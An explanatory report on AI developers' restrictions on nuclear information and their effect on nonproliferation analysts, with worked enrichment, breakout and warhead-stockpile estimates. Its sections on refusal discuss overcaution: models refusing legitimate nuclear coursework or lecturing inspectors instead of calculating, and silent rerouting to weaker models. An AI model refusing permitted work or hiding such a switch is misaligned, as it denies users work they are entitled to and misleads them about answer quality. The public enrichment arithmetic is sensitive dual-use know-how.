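# AI restrictions on nuclear information and the work of arms control, safeguards and nonproliferation analysts

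## What do AI developers withhold on nuclear subjects, and whose work does it touch?

Companies that build large AI models limit what those models tell users about nuclear weapons, because a model that is good at physics and engineering might help someone produce the material for a bomb or build the bomb itself. The limits also affect people who work against the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of their work is figuring out what a weapons programme could do, which requires many of the same facts the programme needs.

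Many kinds of user might ask an AI model how much reactor fuel an enrichment plant of a given size can make in a year. A textbook formula gives the answer. A plant with a capacity of 100,000 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year can make roughly 14.5 tonnes of ordinary power-reactor fuel, somewhat less than one large reactor uses annually. A utility's fuel buyer or a student with an assignment due would want the figure. An arms control analyst would want it to judge whether a government's new plant fits the number of reactors it has. A planner in a covert weapons programme might also ask, as practice for doing the same calculation for weapons-grade uranium.

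An AI company may struggle to tell from a chat whether a user is a legitimate nuclear researcher or somebody trying to learn how to build a bomb, according to the Axios article *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. The facts that would distinguish them, such as the user's employer and what happens to the answer afterwards, mostly lie outside the conversation. Users can volunteer this information, but dishonest users can make it up.

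### Fissile material and the checks on it

Fissile material is material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Every nuclear weapon needs it, and making it takes a larger industrial effort than any other part of building one.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants do this with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each separate the two isotopes only a little, so an operator has to connect many of them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%. Enriched uranium is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) below 20% and highly enriched uranium (HEU) from 20% upwards, and weapons programmes usually aim for around 90%. The same technology works at all these levels, so a plant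 that makes reactor fuel could in principle enrich uranium for weapons, and questions about its fuel output are closely related to questions about bombs.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, so every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel produces some. To extract it, an operator must remove the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Analysts who watch this route look at how long a reactor has run and whether the country has a reprocessing plant, while those who watch the uranium route count centrifuges.

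Safeguards are the inspections, accounting and analysis by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body based in Vienna, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it holds. IAEA inspectors then compare the books with the material, fix seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces for traces of anything the state left out. Their yardstick is the "significant quantity", the amount from which the agency cannot rule out a bomb: 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. (AI companies often call their own protective measures "safeguards" too. "Restrictions" is a less confusing name for those.)

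A state's nuclear weapons programme and a terrorist group's differ mainly in where the fissile material would come from. A government has its own engineers and can spend years and large sums on plants. Its difficulties are industrial production and hiding large buildings from satellites and inspectors. A terrorist group has no realistic prospect of enriching uranium or running a reactor, so it would have to steal or buy fissile material and then find people able to turn it into a device. Knowledge about enrichment is therefore useful chiefly to states, which may need little from a chatbot, while a group with stolen material would look for help with the weapon. The published rules mostly treat these two kinds of knowledge alike, even though they would help different actors.

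### Four groups whose questions look suspicious

Open-source analysts study nuclear programmes from outside government, using inspection reports, satellite images, trade records and other public information. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, publishes estimates of how many warheads each nuclear-armed state has. The Institute for Science and International Security, also in Washington, uses the IAEA's reports on Iran to estimate what the country's centrifuges could produce. Journalists and legislators rely on such estimates because official figures are often secret, and diplomats can cite them in public without exposing an intelligence source. To produce these estimates, an analyst has to reason about a plant as its operator would.

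Disarmament verification researchers study how to check compliance with a possible future treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads. Past agreements between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are large and fairly easy to count. Under a warhead treaty, inspectors would need to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead, and the owner will not let them look inside. Physicists and engineers at universities and government laboratories design measurements and procedures for this and test them on stand-ins. From 2007, for example, Britain and Norway jointly rehearsed dismantling a mock weapon. The researchers produce prototypes, protocols and papers that treaty negotiators and inspectors would eventually use. Their work can hardly avoid questions about warheads themselves, such as what distinguishes a real one from a decoy.

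Investigators of illicit procurement trace the purchases behind secret nuclear programs. A country that wants centrifuges in secret has to buy special metals, pumps and electronics, often through front companies, from firms that do not know the real customer. The best-known case is the network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, which supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before its exposure in 2003 and 2004. Some investigators work for customs services, others for universities or non-profit groups. They map companies and shipments, write case histories and warn about particular goods. Prosecutors and sanctions officials use this work, as do exporters who want to know who they are selling to. An investigator may need to know whether an order for vacuum pumps suits a food factory or a centrifuge hall, and a smuggler needs the same information to prepare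 the paperwork.

IAEA safeguards staff include inspectors who visit plants and analysts in Vienna who combine inspection results with satellite images, laboratory findings and open sources. They assess whether a state has diverted declared material and, where the agency has wider legal powers, whether it has undeclared activities. Their most important readers are the 35 states on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can report a state to the UN Security Council. They are the only one of the four groups whose work rests on a right to enter nuclear sites. How somebody might remove material from a plant unnoticed is a core question of their profession, but when an inspector types it into an AI system, it looks like the start of a plan to do so.

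### What the companies forbid in writing

The outermost restriction is the usage policy, the rules a customer accepts to use the service. It binds the user but does not by itself stop the model from answering a question.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective 12 November 2026, has the most specific nuclear wording of the major developers' policies considered here. It forbids users to design, produce, acquire, test or deploy nuclear weapons, and extends the ban to "developing weapons-critical technology (such as fissile material production, enrichment, or device design)". This groups enrichment with device design, although they matter to different kinds of proliferator. The mention of enrichment appears to be new. The earlier clause, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a third-party record from April, covered the development of nuclear weapons "or their precursors"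 without naming the technology. It is uncertain how much the substance changed. Anthropic wrote in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) of 8 October that most of the revisions clarify existing rules, and that it drew on misuse from the past year, including in weapons development.

On a close reading, the clause should not affect most analysts, because it concerns making and acquiring, and an analyst who estimates a plant's output does neither. An engineer at a civil enrichment company has more reason to wonder, since enrichment technology is what the company develops, though for fuel. Anthropic offers some general reassurance by stating that its prohibitions concern how people use the product and do not exclude any industry as such. The policy's section on computer intrusion also explicitly allows authorised security research, and its section on surveillance similarly protects journalism.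 The weapons section has no such passage, so an arms control researcher who meets a refusal has no sentence in the policy to cite.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, cover the point more briefly. They prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Again, the wording does not cover someone who studies procurement. Another restriction in the same list may matter more to analysts, because it bars use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes" unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved the use. A customs service tracing centrifuge parts would seem to need that approval. The company does not make clear whether a professor needs it when a foreign ministry pays for the study. It may grant exceptions to particular partners, case by case.

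Google's rules are vaguer and, on paper, more accommodating. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, does not name nuclear weapons. It forbids content that facilitates terrorism, violence or illegal activity, but Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Separate guidelines for Google's Gemini app include "guides for building weapons" among the things the model should not produce. An analyst's work could easily fit the scientific exception, but Google decides whether to apply it.

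### From the written rule to the closed account

Users encounter the rules mostly through technical controls, the first of which is refusal trained into the model. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on conversations in which the desired reply to certain requests is to decline or to answer only in general terms. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, not a policy to look up. The tendency depends on subject, phrasing and apparent purpose together, so two wordings of one question can get different replies. If the developer releases an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, the trained refusals come with it, though users can try to remove them. The other controls, described below, stay on the developer's servers.

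A classifier is a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and compares it to an email spam filter. Depending on how the developer sets it up, a concerning label can stop the answer or send the exchange to a reviewer. Anthropic tells customers that running into a block does not in itself indicate a violation. It names programmes through which users can apply for looser settings for computer security and the life sciences, but none for nuclear work.

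A developer can reroute a flagged conversation from the model the user chose to a weaker one instead of blocking it. None of the three companies mentions rerouting in its usage policy. For most people, a simpler answer is better than no answer. For someone doing calculations, it could be worse than no answer, at least if the product doesn't disclose the switch, because the user can't tell by looking at a number whether the weaker model got it wrong.

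The last layer applies to the user's account rather than to a single conversation. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or end the service. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI promises to act when it detects an attempt to plan or carry out violence, with measures up to loss of access, and it allows users to appeal enforcement decisions. Google says on its help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it uses automated detection and human review, followed by notices. After repeated violations, it may restrict the person's AI products or whole Google account, which may also hold their mail and documents. Google's users can appeal too.

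Account review affects analysts differently because their questions recur. An analyst who asks about centrifuges every week for a year leaves a record of a sustained project, unlike a student who asks once. Rewording a refused question is also risky, because Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid users to circumvent their restrictions, and neither specifies what separates an honest second attempt from circumvention.

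AI companies plan for nuclear weapons somewhat differently than for other weapons. In a list of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic ties the capability thresholds of its Responsible Scaling Policy to dangers that include chemical and biological weapons. Reaching these thresholds triggers stronger security and deployment measures. The company assesses nuclear and radiological threats under a separate compliance framework. A nuclear analyst therefore cannot use the rules for biologists, who have drawn more of the public debate, to predict how a model will treat a question about uranium.

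Each of these layers can be too strict or too permissive. Anthropic gives the examples of a system so cautious that it refuses legitimate nuclear engineering coursework and one so permissive that it unintentionally helps a bad actor. Excessive caution can leave an analyst unable to check an estimate before a vote or negotiation, or give an inspector a lecture instead of a calculation. A system that is too permissive can give a proliferator a correct answer that would otherwise have taken months to find. A developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, unless it learns something about the user that the question does not reveal.

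## How do analysts estimate enrichment capacity, breakout time and warhead stockpiles?

An enrichment plant splits the uranium fed into it into two streams, and the total amount of uranium stays the same. The smaller stream, the product, has a higher concentration of uranium-235 than the feed, and the larger one, called tails, has a lower concentration. Analysts outside the plant can therefore work out a good deal about it just by accounting for the uranium, and many published figures on the Iranian and North Korean programmes rely on this accounting at some point.

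### From machines to kilograms of fuel

Let F, P and T stand for the masses of feed, product and tails, and xf, xp and xt for the share of uranium-235 in each. Nothing disappears, so one equation holds for the uranium as a whole and another for the uranium-235:

F = P + T

F · xf = P · xp + T · xt

Together they give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F / P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

Making 1 kg of reactor fuel at 4.5%, with tails at 0.25%, takes about 9.2 kg of natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves about 8.2 kg of tails. These amounts do not depend on the enrichment technology, provided that little material is lost, as the physicist John Holdren points out in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer that Harvard's Belfer Center published in May 2026.

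The mass balance gives the quantities but not the effort. For that, engineers use a textbook "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V measures how far a batch is from an even mixture of the two isotopes. It is zero at 50% and rises towards both ends, so very depleted uranium scores high as well. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters it:

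SWU = P · V(xp) + T · V(xt) − F · V(xf)

For the reactor fuel above, V is about 2.78 for the product, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for the natural uranium. The sum is 2.78 + (8.2 × 5.96) − (9.2 × 4.87), or about 6.9 SWU with unrounded masses. The product has a lower value than the natural uranium it came from because it is closer to an even mixture. The total value still rises because the tails, which have lost much of their uranium-235, have a higher value than the natural uranium.

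Suppose a government announces a fuel plant with 5,000 centrifuges, and an analyst believes that each delivers 1 SWU a year. At 6.9 SWU per kilogram, the plant could produce about 725 kg of fuel a year. According to World Nuclear University (2025), a 1-gigawatt reactor needs about 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so the plant would cover less than 4% of one reactor's needs. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts world capacity for 2025 at 62.9 million SWU a year, more than ten thousand times the plant's capacity.

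The formula is exact, but the inputs are not. The table varies two of them for the same 5,000 machines.

| Output per machine (SWU a year) | Uranium-235 left in the tails | SWU per kg of 4.5% fuel | Fuel per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25% | 6.9 | about 725 kg |
| 0.8 | 0.25% | 6.9 | about 580 kg |
| 1.2 | 0.25% | 6.9 | about 870 kg |
| 1.0 | 0.20% | 7.7 | about 650 kg |
| 1.0 | 0.30% | 6.2 | about 800 kg |

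A 20% error in output per machine changes the result by 20%, or 145 kg in either direction. The operator's choice of tails also affects the result, though less over this range. Holdren explains that this choice is largely commercial. An operator leaves more uranium-235 in the tails when uranium is cheap and enrichment is expensive, and less when the reverse is true. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who counts the centrifuges correctly can still misjudge the plant's output. If each machine delivers only 0.8 SWU and a fifth of the machines stand idle, the plant makes about 465 kg.

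Where inspectors have access, analysts can narrow these ranges by working out the output per centrifuge from the number of centrifuges enriching uranium over a quarter and the amount of product the IAEA reported. Claims by manufacturers or governments about a new model are much less reliable, since centrifuges break and operators stop them for maintenance.

Enrichment capacity can depend more on the type of centrifuge than on the number. Holdren gives a capacity of 50 separative work units (SWU) a year for a typical modern commercial centrifuge, 0.8 to 1 SWU for the oldest Iranian type and 6 to 10 SWU for the newest. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges of four generations. Holdren cites a total capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so the high estimate of capacity is two thirds above the low one, although the estimates of the number of centrifuges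 differ by only a tenth.

Even this wide range is enough to show that Iran's enrichment plants could not have fuelled its one power reactor, at Bushehr, which Holdren estimates needs around 150,000 SWU a year. Russia supplies the fuel anyway. Holdren infers that Iran wanted a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cut-off, a start towards fuelling later reactors, or most likely some combination of these. Choosing among these explanations takes evidence about Iran's intentions, which SWU calculations cannot provide.

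### From a stock to significant quantities

Enrichment capacity describes what a plant could produce in the future. To estimate how much material a state already holds, analysts start with the stock figures in the IAEA's quarterly reports and convert them into significant quantities. For HEU, one significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, estimates Iran's enriched uranium stock on 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli strikes began. Iran held 9,040.5 kg of uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, and 834.4 kg in other forms. The agency sorts the hexafluoride by enrichment level. The last column below shows each mass multiplied by the top of its enrichment range.

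| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

The 440.9 kg in the bottom row thus contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This is an upper limit, because the agency describes the material as enriched "up to 60%" and some of it may be slightly below that. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The figure for the other 8 kg, about a fifth of a significant quantity, is based on Iranian information and estimates from the plants' operating records.

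The masses in these tables count only the uranium and not the fluorine in the compound, so a reader who subtracts the fluorine will understate the stock by about a third. Analysts consider the 60% material more urgent than the 5% material, even though the 5% material contains more uranium-235, because a state would have to do much more separative work on the 5% material. For the same reason, the IAEA uses a looser threshold of 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20%.

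Press reports often convert the result into a number of bombs. *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, a Reuters report in Dawn, said the stock was enough for 10 nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, "according to an IAEA yardstick". Both qualifications are needed, because the yardstick is not a count of weapons and Iran had not enriched the material further when inspectors last saw it. The yardstick is the significant quantity, an accounting threshold that inspectors use to decide how often and how closely to inspect.

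### What inspectors could still verify in late 2026

All the figures above describe June 2025. Nobody outside Iran has been able to update them by inspection since then, and the bombing is only one of the reasons.

The IAEA stopped its verification work when the first strikes began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors visited most of the undamaged facilities at least once before the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The agency then halted its work a second time.

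Part of the gap is older, because since February 2021 Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The agency could count the machines in the declared halls until June 2025, but not any that Iran might have built and stored.

The latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, reaches much the same conclusion as the June report. According to an AFP account in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This means that the agency lacks the evidence to rule out a diversion, not that it has found one. The statement gives no new stock figure to replace the 440.9 kg.

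Bushehr was the one site still open to inspectors. According to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, a Persian version of the November report published by the Iranian news outlet Tabnak, inspectors worked there in September and October. They checked the physical inventory of nuclear material and the design information for the reactor units, and prepared to verify spent fuel that Iran expects to move into dry storage in 2027. This work does not bear on the 60% uranium, because Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and has no enrichment plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported from the Board meeting of 19 November that these were the only inspections of the quarter.

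For the rest, the agency has commercial satellite images, which anybody can buy. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. It could not tell what the vehicles carried. In October its director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Images can support that judgement about large buildings, but they are far less useful for monitoring a stock of uranium that would fit in a small room. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify such highly enriched material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By the November meeting,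 inspectors had missed about seventeen months of these checks.

Open-source analysts now try to fill this gap by inferring where material and machines might be. Until June 2025 they mostly processed the IAEA's numbers. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, but it never explained what they were. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) criticises the June report for giving less detail on the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews, and lists other possible sites: Fordow, a tunnel built at Natanz in 2007, and the complex under nearby Pickaxe Mountain.

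In June 2026, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the precise location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared just before the war. The institute had already assessed, in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, that the plant was to be inside the Isfahan mountain complex. This may well be right, but it is an inference that only a visit could confirm. Western governments and the IAEA are also relying on judgement, not measurement, in believing that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% still exists.

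### Breakout time and the assumptions behind it

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it started today. Analysts estimate it from the state's uranium stock and enrichment capacity. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon. Politicians like the number because it seems to measure how much warning they would have.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal wanted to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for about a decade, and they set the deal's limits to achieve that. Iran could enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges, keep only a small stock of enriched uranium, and enrich to no more than 3.67%. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran exceeded each limit in turn. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. In June 2025,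 shortly before the war, the Institute for Science and International Security put it at two to three days.

These estimates use similar methods. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) attributes the growth in Iran's potential output during the autumn of 2024 to larger stocks of enriched uranium and more advanced centrifuges. Any estimate of breakout time has to quantify both. Stocks matter so much because uranium that is already enriched needs less further separation to reach weapons grade. That is why the nuclear deal with Iran limited stocks as well as centrifuges, and why breakout time shrank faster than the number of centrifuges grew.

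The difference between an estimate of a few days and one of a week or two comes mostly from assumptions that headlines leave out. Analysts must decide whether the state would use its whole stock or only the part near working centrifuges, whether the machines perform as they did last quarter, and how long the operator needs to prepare the plant for a different product. An analyst who allows no preparation time gets a technical minimum, while an official advising a minister may prefer a figure that includes some delay. Analysts also choose how much material counts as one bomb's worth. The institute uses 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, close to the IAEA's yardstick, which some specialists have long argued is too high because it overstates the proliferator's difficulties.

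Analysts find it harder to agree on what breakout estimates are for. A one-year standard gave inspectors time to detect a breakout and governments time to debate a response and impose sanctions or use force. Once the estimate is shorter than the interval between inspections, cutting it by another day or two matters little, because the state might already be able to finish before the next inspection. Critics of breakout estimates add that a government would be foolish to break out at a site full of cameras, and that a secret plant is the more plausible danger. Defenders can reply that a large declared stock of enriched uranium makes a small secret plant more useful, so the declared figures still matter. Both points have merit, but the first favors wider rights to inspect undeclared sites, while the second favors more frequent visits to known plants.

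Since the strikes, analysts have lacked the data they need for this calculation. In September 2025 the institute concluded that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output at the three bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Holdren wrote in May 2026 that it was "impossible to say" how long Iran would need, because he did not know how much of the 60% uranium Iran could reach or how many centrifuges had survived. He thought the few public statements by US officials left open the possibility that Iran had hundreds of working machines. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the institute was describing machines installed at known plants, while Holdren was considering the whole country, including equipment that inspectors had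 not seen since 2021. A precise breakout time for Iran published in late 2026 would therefore deserve suspicion, whether a person or a chatbot produced it.

### Estimating warheads

Nobody outside a government can count its warheads directly, so analysts estimate how much fissile material the state has made, which sets an upper limit on the number of warheads. They also look at its missiles, aircraft and bases to judge how many warheads its armed forces could use.

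The Federation of American Scientists estimates stockpiles mostly by assigning a likely number of warheads to each type of launcher, based on official statements, budget documents, satellite images of bases and any available treaty data. Its researchers can check their estimates against an official count in a few cases, but not for most nuclear-armed states. In 2024 the United States disclosed a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, close to the Federation's estimate of about 3,700.

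The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely quoted world totals. In the SIPRI yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda also lead the Federation's estimates, so a news story that cites SIPRI and the Federation as agreeing is relying largely on the same people for both figures.

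The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts based at Princeton University, estimates stocks of fissile material. For plutonium, its members estimate how much power a reactor has produced and for how long. For HEU, they multiply enrichment capacity by operating time and subtract what the state has used in reactors or blended down. Estimates for the United States and Britain involve less guesswork because both have published histories of their own production. In the early 2020s the panel put the world's stocks at roughly 1,250 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the HEU belongs to Russia and the United States, and a large share of the plutonium is civilian.

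Even careful estimates can differ widely when the inputs are poor, as they are for North Korea, where IAEA inspectors have not worked since 2009. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean nuclear weapons 2024* (2024) estimated that the country might have produced enough material for up to 90 warheads and had probably assembled around 50. SIPRI's latest figure is about 60 assembled warheads, according to Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea’s largest nuclear expansion yet*. Jung's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025) reported the highest of these estimates, a think tank's figure of up to 150, based on production rates and the recent expansion of facilities.

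The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The figure of 50 or 60 is an estimate of the weapons North Korea has assembled, while 90 was an estimate of how many its material would allow. The uncertainty is large even among estimates based on material. An analyst quoted by Straight Arrow News put the country's HEU at about 2,100 kg. If all of it were enriched to 90%, it would contain about 1,890 kg of uranium-235, or about 76 significant quantities, not counting plutonium. Reaching 150 warheads from that stock requires assuming more production, less material in each weapon, or both.

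Analysts calculate the production figure by multiplying several estimates. They measure the floor area of a hall from satellite images, then estimate how many centrifuges fit in it, how much each one produces and for how much of the year they run. If each of those three estimates could be 20% too high or too low, the true output could be anywhere between about half and 1.7 times the central estimate. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, roughly the difference between 150 warheads and 50, even though no single error is large.

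New buildings in North Korea widen the range of estimates further. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* records that in March 2026 the IAEA reported enrichment under way at Kangson and Yongbyon, and a new building at Yongbyon similar to the Kangson facility. The following month, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency called the new building a probable additional enrichment plant. North Korea claims that its capacity to produce nuclear material more than doubled in five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The government has an interest in making that claim, but it is hard to dismiss entirely given the construction visible from above.

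### Does this arithmetic help a weapons programme?

An AI developer could reasonably worry about every calculation so far, since the same formulas apply to bomb material. A classifier that has learned to associate uranium, centrifuges and kilograms with danger could flag these calculations because they involve all three.

The formulas themselves give little cause for concern. World Nuclear University publishes the mass balance in its slides, and the WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Enrichment Calculator* does the calculations for free in a web browser. Holdren's public explainer works through weapons cases as well as reactor ones and refers readers to another calculator, from the enrichment company Urenco. Physicists developed the theory in the 1940s, and any likely user in a weapons programme already has what they need of it. A state planning for centrifuges employs engineers who learned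 it early in their training, while a terrorist group has no centrifuges to apply it to. A correct SWU calculation from a model therefore gives almost no uplift, meaning help beyond what the person could get without the model.

Such a programme would still have to build centrifuges that survive at very high speed, keep thousands of them running together and hide the plant, all of which are difficult. Help with any of these might save a state months or years, and parts of the technology fall under Restricted Data, the US secrecy category for nuclear information. Analysts mostly don't need this information, because they can estimate a plant's output if they know that a machine delivers about 1 SWU a year, even if they don't know how its makers achieved that.

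Some of the legitimate questions analysts ask do approach design, operation or concealment. When output drops at a plant, an analyst will want to know whether the machines are failing and why, and so would the operator. How soon Iran could rebuild has become a central question since 2025, and a good answer identifies the bottlenecks, which a planner could use to set priorities. Searching for the missing uranium also requires some thought about where a government would put it. Analysts can usually ask these questions in less detail than an engineer would. For example, they can ask whether a shortage of some component would delay rebuilding by months or years without asking how to make the component. A developer could draw a line there with some confidence, though not with certainty.

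The more serious objection is that a model might combine public facts into something that none of its sources contains. Intelligence services have long treated collections of harmless facts as potentially sensitive for this reason. Without a model, somebody has to find each fact, notice that two sources contradict each other, choose the right one and see how it fits with a third in another language. On this view, "it is all on the internet" is a poor defence, because this work was part of the protection and a model might do it in a minute.

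The objection is strong for some subjects but very weak for the mass balance, because a single slide contains the whole method and there is nothing to assemble. The same is true of converting 440.9 kg into significant quantities. Synthesis could matter for subjects such as the engineering of the machines, where the public record is scattered and incomplete and an error would delay a programme for a long time. A developer could therefore ask whether one ordinary public page would fully answer a request. If it would, refusing protects nothing. If the answer would require joining many fragments into a working procedure, the fact that each fragment is public does little to show that answering is safe.

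This test does not give analysts everything they want. Even if a model often refuses plain SWU calculations, an analyst loses only a few minutes, because free calculators exist. AI help is more valuable for slower work, such as comparing ten years of quarterly reports, tracing why two institutes disagree, or running an estimate under forty sets of assumptions to see which assumption affects the result most. This work is also synthesis, but it produces an estimate of what a programme can do, while the dangerous kind produces instructions for doing it. A filter that reacts only to the subject matter will miss this difference.

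## Why does research on verifying warheads come close to weapons design?

An analyst who has estimated a country's arsenal from outside cannot tell whether a particular sealed container holds a warhead. Inspectors would have to determine this repeatedly under a treaty that limited the warheads themselves, because a government could hand in convincing fakes and keep the real weapons. This task, called warhead authentication, requires inspectors to confirm that an object presented as a nuclear warhead is real without learning its design.

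A measurement good enough to expose a clever fake usually records something about the materials inside a warhead and how they fit together. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that leaked design details could shorten another country's path to a weapon and weaken the owner's confidence in its own deterrent. There is also a legal reason for secrecy, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help others acquire weapons and forbids the others to accept such help. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), many argue that disclosing a warhead's composition to inspectors would break these rules. Even a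 government that wanted to be completely open might therefore have to keep inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons, such as Norway or Brazil, from seeing inside.

### What New START left uncounted

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally. The offer was for one year and excluded verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

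The treaty had provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, but both governments halted them during the COVID-19 pandemic, long before the treaty expired. Russia then suspended its participation in February 2023, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

Even when inspections were running, nobody authenticated the warheads. Inspectors counted them indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carried them, and this method misses warheads in storage. New START put no limit on stored, tactical or retired warheads. Kowitt's team cites data exchanges showing 2,893 deployed warheads in the United States and Russia together, while the U.S. stockpile alone was 3,748 in 2023.

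A successor treaty could go back to counting launchers. If it covered all warheads, negotiators would need an authentication method that both militaries already trusted, and none exists. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. The evidence for every method below therefore comes from laboratories, simulations and rehearsals.

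Negotiators could also avoid measuring warheads, for instance by tagging, sealing and tracking their containers. Tags can show that a container is the one inspectors saw last year, but not that it held a warhead then. A 2020 slide deck from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security compares the options and rates direct confirmation highest for confidence in a declared inventory, though direct confirmation is also very intrusive.

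### Checking properties or comparing objects

The methods fall into two families, which *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reviews in detail. Jie Yan, from a Chinese weapons research institute, and Alexander Glaser, from Princeton, wrote the paper.

With the attribute approach, the parties agree on properties that a warhead should have and a threshold for each. An instrument might check whether an object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapon-grade and whether there is more than an agreed minimum. Inspectors need no reference warhead, and they can test the instrument on unclassified material. However, an object could pass without being a warhead, because a can containing enough weapon-grade plutonium would satisfy all three checks.

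With the template approach, an instrument records a radiation "fingerprint" from a reference warhead and compares other objects with it. The parties have to agree on how close a match must be, but not on what the right values are. The reference warhead must be genuine, so a common proposal is for inspectors to pick it at random from missiles on active duty, since a government would be taking a great risk if it put fakes there. The parties also have to store the fingerprint, which is secret, or keep the reference warhead under joint guard.

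Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit large numbers of identical weapons and are harder to cheat, while attributes suit a mix of weapon types.

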